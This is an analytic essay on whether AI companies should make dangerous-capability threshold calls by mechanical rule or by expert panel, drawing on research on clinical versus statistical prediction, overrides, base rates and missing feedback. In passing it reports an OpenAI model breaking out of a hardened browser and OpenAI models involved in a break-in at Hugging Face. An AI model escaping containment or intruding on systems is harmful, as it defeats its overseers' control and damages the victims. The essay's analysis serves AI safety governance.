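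Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested an extreme version of this idea. They used records on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, using random non-negative weights. In one test, they applied the same weights to every candidate in a sample, compared the totals with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and repeated this 10,000 times. In another, they drew new random weights for every candidate.

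| Method of combining the seven ratings | Financial firm | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Weights fitted to the same sample | .25 | .40 | .30 |

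Using the same random weights for every candidate did better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs at the financial firm and in every run for the two food-retail samples. At the retailer, the psychologists did about as well on average as random weights redrawn for each candidate. The fitted weights would do worse on new candidates, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people.

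The random formulas still relied on the psychologists' ratings of the seven qualities. According to Dawes, people are good at deciding what to look for and whether it should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining the information.

Equal weights therefore need no data on past outcomes, but someone still has to know which inputs matter and in which direction, and put them on a common scale. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra included a perfect score on a benchmark and a break-out from a hardened browser, and nobody can add these up without deciding how much one counts relative to the other. Employers usually settle this by looking at how much candidates vary on each test, but an AI company has few comparable models from which to estimate that variation.

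Meijer and colleagues warn that equal weighting can also predict worse than the best input alone when that input predicts strongly, the others predict weakly, and all of them overlap. An AI company that gave each of a dozen cheap automated tests the same weight as one careful trial by human experts could run into this problem.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one input make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for students, since good grades can compensate for a mediocre test. But a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions, however badly it does on the other. A company could write a mechanical either-or rule, but the research on equal and random weights would offer little support for it because that research tested sums.

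### Weights fitted to past outcomes

A formula fitted to past cases can show which inputs predict the outcome and how strongly. This is the only advantage of rules that requires data on outcomes. According to Dawes, fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights only once there are about 15 to 20 past cases for each input. A rule based on ten AI evaluations would therefore need 150 to 200 models whose dangerousness somebody had established independently of those evaluations.

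Organisations with small samples can sometimes borrow data from similar ones. Dawes and colleagues describe an analysis of admissions to 82 law schools over three years. A statistician calculated the best weights for each school, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. On new students, these adjusted weights generally did better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. Several AI companies could do the same, but they would need outcomes to pool, as the law schools had in their students' grades.

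A rule keeps some of its advantage without fitted weights. In Yu and Kuncel's samples, equal weights came within .06 to .08 of the fitted ones, even though the comparison favored the fitted weights. A company that can't fit weights mainly loses the chance to find out that it has included a useless input or misunderstood a useful one.

Dawes even considered using rules when nobody can measure the outcome. A graduate school might want students who will eventually fulfil themselves as professionals, which it could not assess until at least 20 years after they finished. The admissions committee would still have some idea that intelligence and past accomplishments help, so Dawes suggested that it might add up measures of these rather than rely on intuition. This is the closest case in this literature to an AI threshold call, but without outcomes Dawes could not test whether the sum did better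 than the committee. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that lacked outcome data for the same reason.

### Leaving out irrelevant information

People who judge holistically often give weight to information that has little value. Meijer and colleagues note that an impression from an unstructured interview can dilute valid information from grades or tests, making the judge's prediction worse than it would have been without the interview. Dawes and colleagues add that people are swayed by how a problem is worded and by how easily examples come to mind. A formula is not subject to these errors once its designers have settled on the inputs.

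It is less clear how much useful information a rule discards along with the irrelevant kind. Dawes and colleagues say that the part of expert judgment a weighted sum cannot reproduce is consistently unrelated to accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth's later figure of .17 for experts suggests that this is too strong, and that experts sometimes do notice things of value. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert may spot a rare red flag that no formula includes, but they argue that experts lose more by seeing red flags where there are none, and that over many cases the errors outnumber the insights. In their data, the psychologists did no better than the random formulas, even though they may have seen test profiles and résumés as well as the seven ratings.

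An AI company would not need outcome data from past releases to exclude some information. A planned launch date or a competitor's recent announcement, for example, has no bearing on whether a model can build a weapon. But the relevance of other information, such as a reviewer's suspicion that a test was broken, is in dispute.

### What each advantage needs

| Advantage | Data on past outcomes | Many similar cases | Valid inputs | Disinterested scorers |
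|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Only to check that it helps | Only to build a model of a judge | Yes | Yes, for the inputs |
| Equal or random weights | No, if people know the direction of each input | No, but enough to set a common scale | Yes | Yes, for the inputs |
| Fitted weights | Yes | Yes, about 15 to 20 per input | Some; fitting gives useless inputs little weight | Partly; fitting can allow for a steady bias |
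| Leaving out irrelevant information | Only where relevance is in dispute | No | Yes, with nothing important missing | Yes, to choose and score the inputs |

Fitting a formula to interviewers' ratings offers some protection against bias, because the formula allows for ratings that are always inflated by the same amount. Equal weights, which are what an AI company could realistically use, offer no such protection. A company can also leave the launch date out of its formula while the people scoring the tests still know it.

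### The argument for transfer

The case for using mechanical rules in AI threshold calls can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the settings that researchers have tested, rules usually predict at least as well as experts, and often better.
2. They do so because they are consistent, use adequate weights, learn from past outcomes and leave out irrelevant information.
3. These causes also operate in AI threshold calls.
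4. A company should use whichever procedure predicts more accurately.
5. Therefore, a company should prefer a mechanical rule for its threshold calls.

Premise 1 has strong support in hiring and much weaker support in medical diagnosis, where doctors did at least as well as the published rule in most comparisons.

Premise 2 is plausible, but researchers have not established how much each cause contributes. Neumann and colleagues attribute the rules' advantage to consistency. Yet in Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, consistency alone gained experts only .03, while in the hiring samples that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, the rule led the experts by .16. The gap may arise because lens model studies usually compare each judge with that judge's own model. Yu and Kuncel's samples each involved 23 to 30 psychologists, most of whom can have seen only a handful of candidates, so differences in how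 the psychologists weighed the ratings also counted against the experts. If such differences are the larger problem, one company's panel might gain little from a rule. A rule shared by several companies could still be valuable, because it would prevent the same test results from leading to different calls at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence. To test it, researchers could give the same evaluation results to a rule and to a panel of reviewers, then compare both sets of decisions with what the AI models later proved able to do. The older studies made no such comparison, so they support the premise only by analogy.

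Premise 4 leaves a gap between predicting well and deciding well. Most of the research on weights and consistency measures accuracy by correlation, which doesn't change if a judge rates every case too low by the same amount. A panel that rated every AI model two points too safe on a ten-point scale would have the same correlation with the truth as an unbiased panel, but it could make the wrong call on every model near the threshold. Karelaia and Hogarth also caution that their measures treat errors in both directions as equally serious, which may not be appropriate outside the laboratory.

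Most of the known differences between threshold calls and the older settings bear on premise 3. A company that makes few calls, about models that can do things no earlier model could, cannot fit weights and may not know which inputs matter ("Rare and unprecedented cases"). The small number of calls also affects premise 4, since a better average is worth less to someone who decides only a few times. If a company never learns whether it was right, it cannot find and correct a bad rule ("Decisions without outcome feedback"). Tests that are weak evidence of real harm make outcomes less predictable, which reduces the gain from consistency ("Immature measurements of AI capability").

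A company has a stake in the answer, so its staff may skew the scores before any rule combines them. But they may skew a holistic judgment at least as easily, which is a reason to want a rule whether or not premise 2 holds ("When interested parties do the scoring"). That reason applies only while the rule stays fixed. If the company can change the weights or the cut-off after seeing a model's results, it loses the consistency that made formulas successful ("When the decision-maker can rewrite the rule").

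## Rare and unprecedented cases

The catastrophes that AI companies want to prevent seldom happen, so most alarms tend to be false, whether a rule or an expert raises them. Each company also makes few threshold calls, so it is less obvious why the company should care which method does better on average. Finally, each new model can do things that no earlier model could. This novelty is the hardest of the three problems for a mechanical rule, because the rule's designers may never have considered the fact that settles the case.

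### Rare harms and common crossings

Suppose that 1 case in 100 is dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous cases and 90% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 cases, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

Statisticians call the share of dangerous cases the base rate. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone. If 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, someone who declares them all harmless is right 99% of the time, so by this standard a test that is right only 90% of the time makes decisions worse.

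But the standard counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The test raises 11 false alarms for each dangerous case it catches, so acting on its alarms makes sense if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A company worried about thousands of deaths could easily consider a miss that much worse. A second test also helps. If it is 90% accurate too and its errors are independent of the first test's, 45% of the cases both tests flag are dangerous. OpenAI's deep dives could improve on its automated evaluations in this way. They would help less if both kinds of test relied on the same mistaken idea of how attackers work.

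Experts have had trouble with this kind of prediction too. Dawes and colleagues note that in the study of violence on a psychiatric ward, trained clinicians made the same predictions as untrained high-school students. In 1928 a sociologist, Burgess, studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois, in the earliest comparison of rules and experts that Grove and Meehl know of. His rule counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which parolees would succeed, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. A low base rate is therefore a reason to distrust alarms in general, but no particular reason to prefer an expert's alarms to a rule's.

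The 8% figure also fits the harm better than it fits the crossing of a capability threshold. AI models have been getting steadily more capable, so a company that keeps improving its models will probably cross any given threshold sooner or later. For a model that is close to the line, the base rate might be 50% rather than 1%. The same test, right 90% of the time either way, then gives very different results:

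| Share of cases that are dangerous | Alarms that are correct | Cleared cases that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

At a base rate of 50%, a company can trust most alarms, but one in ten of the models it clears has crossed the threshold, so it should worry more about false reassurance than about false alarms. If a company fixes its cut-off in advance, when crossings are unlikely, the cut-off becomes too lenient as crossings become likely, even if the test stays just as accurate.

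Severe harm can remain rare after a model crosses a threshold, because someone still has to successfully misuse the model. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. A handful of releases is too few to check such a figure. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Operators would need about 30,000 plant-years without such a death to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below this limit.

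A company can at least test whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a mechanical rule for capability thresholds is more likely to work than one that converts test results into the probability of a catastrophe.

### Decisions made once

In their book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein write that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once" (quoted in LSE's *Book Review*, 2022). They reject the view that a method that does better over hundreds of cases is of little use to someone who has to get one decision right, as a company may think when it makes a threshold call.

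They argue that a single judgment can be noisy even though nobody sees what another panel would have concluded. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same financial data on one company and asked them to value it. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44%. The firm discovered this from just one case, without knowing what the company was really worth. An AI company could run the same test with the evidence on one model if its reviewers wrote down their conclusions before discussing them.

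Grove and Meehl make a related argument that probabilities matter even in a single decision. In their example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner would be foolish to conclude that his choice doesn't matter just because he will play only once.

Consistency doesn't always improve the odds of a correct call, but it can do so even for a decision made only once. Suppose a model's true danger is 7 on a ten-point scale and the threshold is 6. Review panels are right on average, but their ratings follow a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A panel drawn at random has a 31% chance of rating the model below the threshold and missing the danger. If a more consistent procedure halves the standard deviation, that chance falls to 16%.

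Now suppose the panels rate this model at 5 on average, two points too low. With the wider spread, a panel still has a 31% chance of making the correct call by luck. Halving the spread reduces that chance to 16%, and a rule that always gives the model a 5 is certain to make the wrong call.

Statisticians often measure error by its average square. Reducing noise always lowers this measure, because it equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. A threshold call has only two possible answers, so this guarantee does not carry over. In a one-off call, reducing noise helps if the procedure would usually give the right answer and hurts if it would usually give the wrong one.

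A better method may also look worse for a long time. Suppose an AI company had a rule that was right 82% of the time and a panel that was right 74% of the time, as in the bank-lending study. If their errors were independent, the rule would be right more often than the panel in 47% of runs of five calls. The panel would do better in 24%, and the two would tie in the rest. The company would still be wise to choose the rule, but it could learn little from five calls about whether it had chosen well.

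The revolver story also leaves out the hardest part of an AI threshold call, because the prisoner knows how many rounds are in each gun. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that deciding which group of past cases should supply the probability for a new one is a real problem. They illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, which has a different figure for each group he belongs to, each correct for that group. Insurers' tables give one figure for white men aged 75. The figure rises if the group is limited to men with his heart-valve damage, and falls if it is further limited to those who walk five miles a day and have given up smoking.

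One traditional solution is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable figure. But ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, and even an insurer has too few customers to fill them all. An AI company has far fewer cases. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it could have compared Astra with all of OpenAI's earlier models. None of them had reached the Critical level, which suggests a base rate near zero. It could also have compared Astra with other models that had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but there may have been none, in which case the comparison would give no base rate.

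Experts cannot avoid this problem by relying on intuition. Dawes and colleagues point out that even experts who claim to judge purely by intuition defend their judgments by citing experience with similar people. A reviewer who thinks a new model looks dangerous is also comparing it with something, perhaps earlier models or human hackers. If the comparison is poor, it harms the reviewer's judgment as much as it would harm a formula.

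### The broken leg

A rule can still work for a case unlike any earlier one. Grove and Meehl observe that every explosion is unique, yet each follows the laws of chemistry. Chemists know those laws, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a new AI model will be able to do, so the designers of a rule for AI are more likely to leave out something important.

Meehl described this problem in 1954 with an example that later writers call the broken-leg case. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given evening. For Professor X, it gives a probability of .84 for Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick with .84.

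Grove and Meehl argue that such facts matter even though each is rare, because together they can affect a large share of cases. If there were 50 such facts, each present in 1% of cases independently of the others, about 40% of cases would have at least one. A designer could not list them all, and most of those listed would be irrelevant to any particular case.

Even so, Grove and Meehl argue that experts should rarely depart from a rule, and they give a simple proof. If an expert and a rule agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, they are equally accurate on those 80, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 20. An expert who is right on 12 of those 20 does better overall than the rule. In most of the studies, experts did no better overall, so they cannot have been right more often than wrong when they disagreed with the rule.

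This proof is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Roughly half of the studies in Grove and Meehl's tally were ties, and in a tie the expert's departures do about as much good as harm. Many disagreements also have nothing to do with a broken leg. The expert may have weighted the usual facts differently or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl admitted that good departures could be hidden among these ordinary errors. If so, an expert told never to override might do even worse, because she would lose her few good overrides and keep her inconsistent weights. Grove and Meehl recommended overriding a rule only for very clear reasons, but knew of no study that had tested this advice.

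They explained that the broken leg is so clear a case because anyone can confirm that Professor X is in a cast, and everyone agrees on how a hip cast affects a person's ability to go out. Most reasons for overriding a prediction about human behaviour fail at least one of these tests. A parole official may believe that a prisoner has changed, but other officials may disagree, and nobody knows how strongly such a change predicts good conduct.

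### What happened when people overrode rules

Some small experiments had already let people see a rule and depart from it. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which participants picked which of several baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following the rule. Psychologists who were given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis also did worse than the rule. But Dawes and colleagues caution that researchers had studied people using a rule this way in only a few settings.

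In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) later studied overrides on a much larger scale, using real decisions at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Its developers had built it by matching earlier applicants' answers with their later performance. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

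The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because half of those who left did so within 99 days and the firms had paid to train them. Introducing the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%. The researchers then studied 445 managers who made 91,000 hires with the test. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while rejecting a green one, or hired a red applicant while rejecting a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible given their applicants and the number of jobs.

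Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. For some firms, the researchers also had data on output per hour, and they found no sign that the exceptions brought in more productive people. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

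Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they could see who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would therefore look as if he had ignored the test. They compared managers at the same location to reduce such problems, but discretion was not randomly assigned to managers.

Bail, like parole, is a closer parallel to AI threshold calls. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant and a judge makes the final decision. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

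A lenient judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she thinks its predictions are wrong. To separate these motives, Angelova and colleagues estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested for a new crime if the algorithm had released the same share as each judge, then compared that with the judge's own results. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by relying, as the New York bail study did, on courts assigning cases to judges nearly at random.

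Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is good evidence that some people can spot useful facts that a rule leaves out.

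The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race, and they also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

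The hiring and bail studies thus have similar results for most decision-makers, but the bail study also identifies a skilled minority. A city could give its best judges more freedom than the rest, because it has many decisions from each judge and can compare the results. An AI company makes too few threshold calls to identify its best reviewers this way. Seniority would be a poor substitute, since experience did not distinguish the better judges.

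### Decisive facts about new models

Facts that a rule leaves out should matter more often for new AI models than for job applicants or defendants. A designer who has seen thousands of defendants knows most of the ways they differ, whereas the designer of an AI rule has seen only models that lack the new abilities. The AI rule is also likely to be weaker, because nobody has fitted it to past outcomes as the hiring test's developers did with theirs. Overriding a weak rule does less damage when the reviewer is wrong and more good when she is right. The hiring and bail studies therefore probably overstate how much an AI company would lose by allowing overrides.

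Reviewers would recognise some kinds of decisive fact more easily than others. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 comes close to a broken-leg case. If a rule based on benchmark scores had classed the OpenAI models involved as harmless, OpenAI should have overridden the rule. Investigators could confirm that the break-in had happened, and it showed that the models could break into a real company's systems. It would still take judgment to decide whether one break-in was enough to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

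It is harder to find an equally clear fact showing that a model is safe. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try the right approach. A reviewer who wants to overrule a worrying score therefore usually has to argue that the score is misleading. Such arguments resemble the parole official's belief that a prisoner has changed. Other reviewers may dispute the facts, and nobody has measured how often such reasoning is correct.

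Some of these arguments can be tested, however. OpenAI could check whether Astra owed its perfect ExploitBench score to its training data by trying the model on newer flaws. Unlike a bail judge, who cannot experiment on a defendant before deciding whether to release him, AI reviewers can often experiment on a model. If the company gives them time, they can check their suspicions about a test and produce results that others can verify.

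An override is therefore more defensible when it is based on a demonstrated ability or a confirmed fault in a test than when it is based on a general impression of the model. Overrides towards caution are easier to support with a demonstration, but they can also be mistaken. A company could start to hold back harmless models after one dramatic incident, much as the weaker judges detained low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's crime.

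## Decisions without outcome feedback

Researchers could tell the better bail judges from the weaker ones because court records show, within months of a release, whether the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. An AI company seldom learns so clearly whether a threshold call was right. A rule for making these calls therefore has no track record to support it, but the company's reviewers have also had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

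### Why the answer seldom arrives

Some harm would come long after the decision. Koessler and colleagues consider counting only harm that occurs within 12 months, which would fit a company's yearly planning, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. If an attack happened, investigators would have to work out whether it would have happened without the model. The evidence for this is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

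A correct call can also prevent the very harm that would have shown it to be correct:

| The company's call | What it usually sees if the model is dangerous | What it usually sees if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed, released normally | Perhaps harm, perhaps years later | No harm |
| Crossed, released with safeguards | No harm, if the safeguards work | No harm |
| Crossed, held back | No harm | No harm |

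Even after a normal release, a year without visible harm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a released model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing visible harm in a year. After a year without visible harm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 49.5%.

### Seeing results only for released cases

Statisticians call part of this difficulty the selective-labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, which people observe only for cases that received a certain decision. The parole and bail studies both had this problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever decisions screen people in or out. For example, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they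 investigate.

*Ground(less) Truth* treats a decision that changes the outcome as a separate problem from one that leaves the outcome unobserved. An AI company faces both problems. If it holds a model back, it never sees what the model would have done in public, and if it adds safeguards, it changes what happens.

According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a formula fitted to selectively labelled data estimates something other than what its users want to know. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to offend if released, but the formula estimates how likely this is among people whom earlier judges considered safe enough to release.

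The bail studies worked around the problem because courts assigned cases almost at random to judges who differed in strictness. AI companies differ in strictness too, so a lenient company's release of a model might show what would have happened if a stricter company had released a similar one. But nobody assigns models to companies at random, and similar models may have different safeguards and users.

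*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another solution, which is to assume a bad outcome whenever many decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. For threshold calls, this would mean assuming that reviewers are right whenever they agree, but the company needs to find out whether they are.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which researchers can compare algorithms precisely with human decision-makers. Among cases with the same recorded information, the decision to release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of release. If a judge relied on unrecorded information, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of counting errors. Threshold calls are likely to fail both conditions,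 because reviewers form unrecorded impressions from transcripts and a responsible company would not release its most dangerous models without safeguards.

### The objection that nobody can validate the rule

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed in their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They accept that an algorithm is worth building only if its designers are confident they have the right variables, can measure the outcome reliably, and have a body of similar cases. The benefit must also justify the cost, and changing conditions must be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

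An AI company easily meets the condition about stakes, since a wrong call could do so much harm, but it has trouble meeting all the others. It can still write a rule without fitting the rule's weights to past outcomes, but then it has no evidence that the inputs and cut-off are right. The rule would apply its designers' opinions consistently, but those opinions might be wrong.

Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgment, although they cite evidence that people become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. Monitoring is even harder without results. A bank can see when its lending formula starts approving too many bad loans, but an AI company's rule could fail for years without any visible sign.

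This is a strong objection to the claim that a mechanical rule for threshold calls is more accurate than a panel of experts. It doesn't show that the panel is more accurate, because nobody has validated the panel either.

### What experts need in order to learn

According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that good expert judgment develops only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein name two. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

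In one study, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and listed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses had the chance to learn these signs because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones had an infection.

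As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet his sense of understanding each candidate remained as strong as before. He and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. A reviewer's strong feeling that an AI model is safe therefore deserves little weight unless she has had the chance to learn what safe models look like.

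Feedback can also mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a doctor in early 20th-century New York who was known for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made his predictions after feeling patients' tongues, and they always came true because his hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" if it is accurate, plentiful and clearly tied to the judgment.

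Hogarth and colleagues compare the situation in which people learn with the one in which they apply what they learned. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error. An employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed learns from only part of the applicant pool. If she also gives the people she hires excellent mentors, their success is weaker evidence that she chose well. Because these mismatches are systematic, more experience may not correct them. Reviewers of frontier AI models face both mismatches, and they also have to make predictions about models more capable than any they have seen.

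In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 mathematical model, which showed that people can become confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. Suppose that 80% of applicants would do a job well, and that an employer chooses among them no better than chance. If training raises her hires' success rate to 90%, she may conclude that she is good at choosing people. A review panel that guessed could build up a similar record, because most AI models would cause no catastrophe whatever the panel decided.

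Their best-known illustration is a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The good service itself brings good tips, so he seems to be right. He could test himself by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, at the risk of losing income. An AI company could run the same experiment only by releasing, without safeguards, models it believed to be dangerous, which would be indefensible.

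When feedback does arrive, it can leave overly cautious mistakes uncorrected for longer than overly permissive ones. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager abandons a new process after a bad start and never finds out whether it would have improved. A company that holds back a harmless type of model, whether through its own judgment or because its rule is too strict, may likewise never discover its mistake, whereas a company that releases a dangerous one may eventually see the damage.

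### When neither side can learn

According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms have two advantages over people when cues are weak. They find cues that people miss, and they use them consistently. Without data on outcomes, a rule for threshold calls would have only the second advantage. There would also be much less reason to expect reviewers to have skilled intuition about catastrophic harm.

Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. AI reviewers get quick feedback on whether a model can complete a task or whether a test is faulty, so they have a chance to become good at judging these things. But they get almost no feedback on whether a given ability leads to mass casualties. Success with the first kind of judgment may make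 them overconfident about the second, much as Kahneman and Klein say financial analysts who know a firm well can be overconfident about its stock.

Political forecasting offers evidence from a field where feedback is slow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events and waited to see what happened. Kahneman and Klein write that these highly educated and experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict over the long term.

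Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, also compared the experts with crude formulas that extended past rates or recent trends. He found no area in which the experts clearly did better. This is evidence that experts don't automatically regain the advantage when feedback is slow. But Tetlock could compare the two because the events eventually happened or didn't, and the formulas had a history to extend. An AI company can extend a trend in test scores to guess when a model will reach a certain level, but a formula that extended the record of AI catastrophes would predict none until the first one happened.

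Missing feedback is therefore reason to doubt claims of accuracy on both sides, without favouring either. A company has to choose on grounds it can check without outcomes, such as whether two panels reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### Breaking a rare disaster into parts

Other industries also have to judge the risk of disasters without waiting for them to happen. US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is far too low to check by experience. Engineers instead draw diagrams called fault trees, which show the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to an accident, and estimate how often each part fails.

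Suppose an aircraft has three backup systems, any one of which is enough to land safely, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. The engineers can test each system for thousands of hours, so they can measure each failure rate from real outcomes. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If a fault in shared wiring disables all three systems once in 100,000 hours, the true risk is about 10,000 times the calculated risk.

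Koessler and colleagues mention dividing up the risk of a biological attack in a similar way, with separate assessors estimating how much a model would help at each stage, from the initial idea to the release. But few of these estimates would rest on anything like an engineer's test records. If assessors estimated half the true chance of success at each of five stages, the combined estimate would be too low by a factor of 32. Attackers can also look for a route around a difficult stage, so failure data from one group's attempt may not apply to the next.

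Good data on parts would still not tell a company how much risk to accept. UK nuclear regulation sets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on a member of the public's yearly risk of death, and treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, an approach common in UK safety regulation. Regulators disagree far more about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, UK limits for transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels allow 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few set them by weighing costs against benefits.

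### Practice forecasts and near misses

An AI company could give its reviewers faster feedback by asking them smaller questions. Before a test, each reviewer could state the probability that the model will pass, or that outside testers will find a way around a safeguard within three months. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a reviewer who gave it 90% would score 0.81, and one who gave it 60% would score 0.36. Over dozens of forecasts, the scores would begin to show which reviewers, or which rules, deserve more trust.

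Einhorn and Hogarth report that most people's probabilities match actual frequencies poorly, and that training in one task gives only limited help with others. A reviewer who becomes good at forecasting test results may therefore still be poor at forecasting catastrophes. Simulation can help up to a point. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a simulated process produce one outcome after another, and then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people typically get wrong. But if a simulation's designers misunderstand how attackers work, reviewers will learn the designers' mistakes.

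Near misses more closely resemble the disasters that risk thresholds are meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect data on near misses, small-scale harm and the conditions that lead to them. These events should be more common than disasters, so a company could check its earlier judgments against them. But they are hard to interpret. If a company stops a dangerous request at the last moment, this may show that the safeguards work or that they almost failed. A company also learns only of the incidents it detects, so a fall in recorded incidents may mean better safety or worse monitoring.

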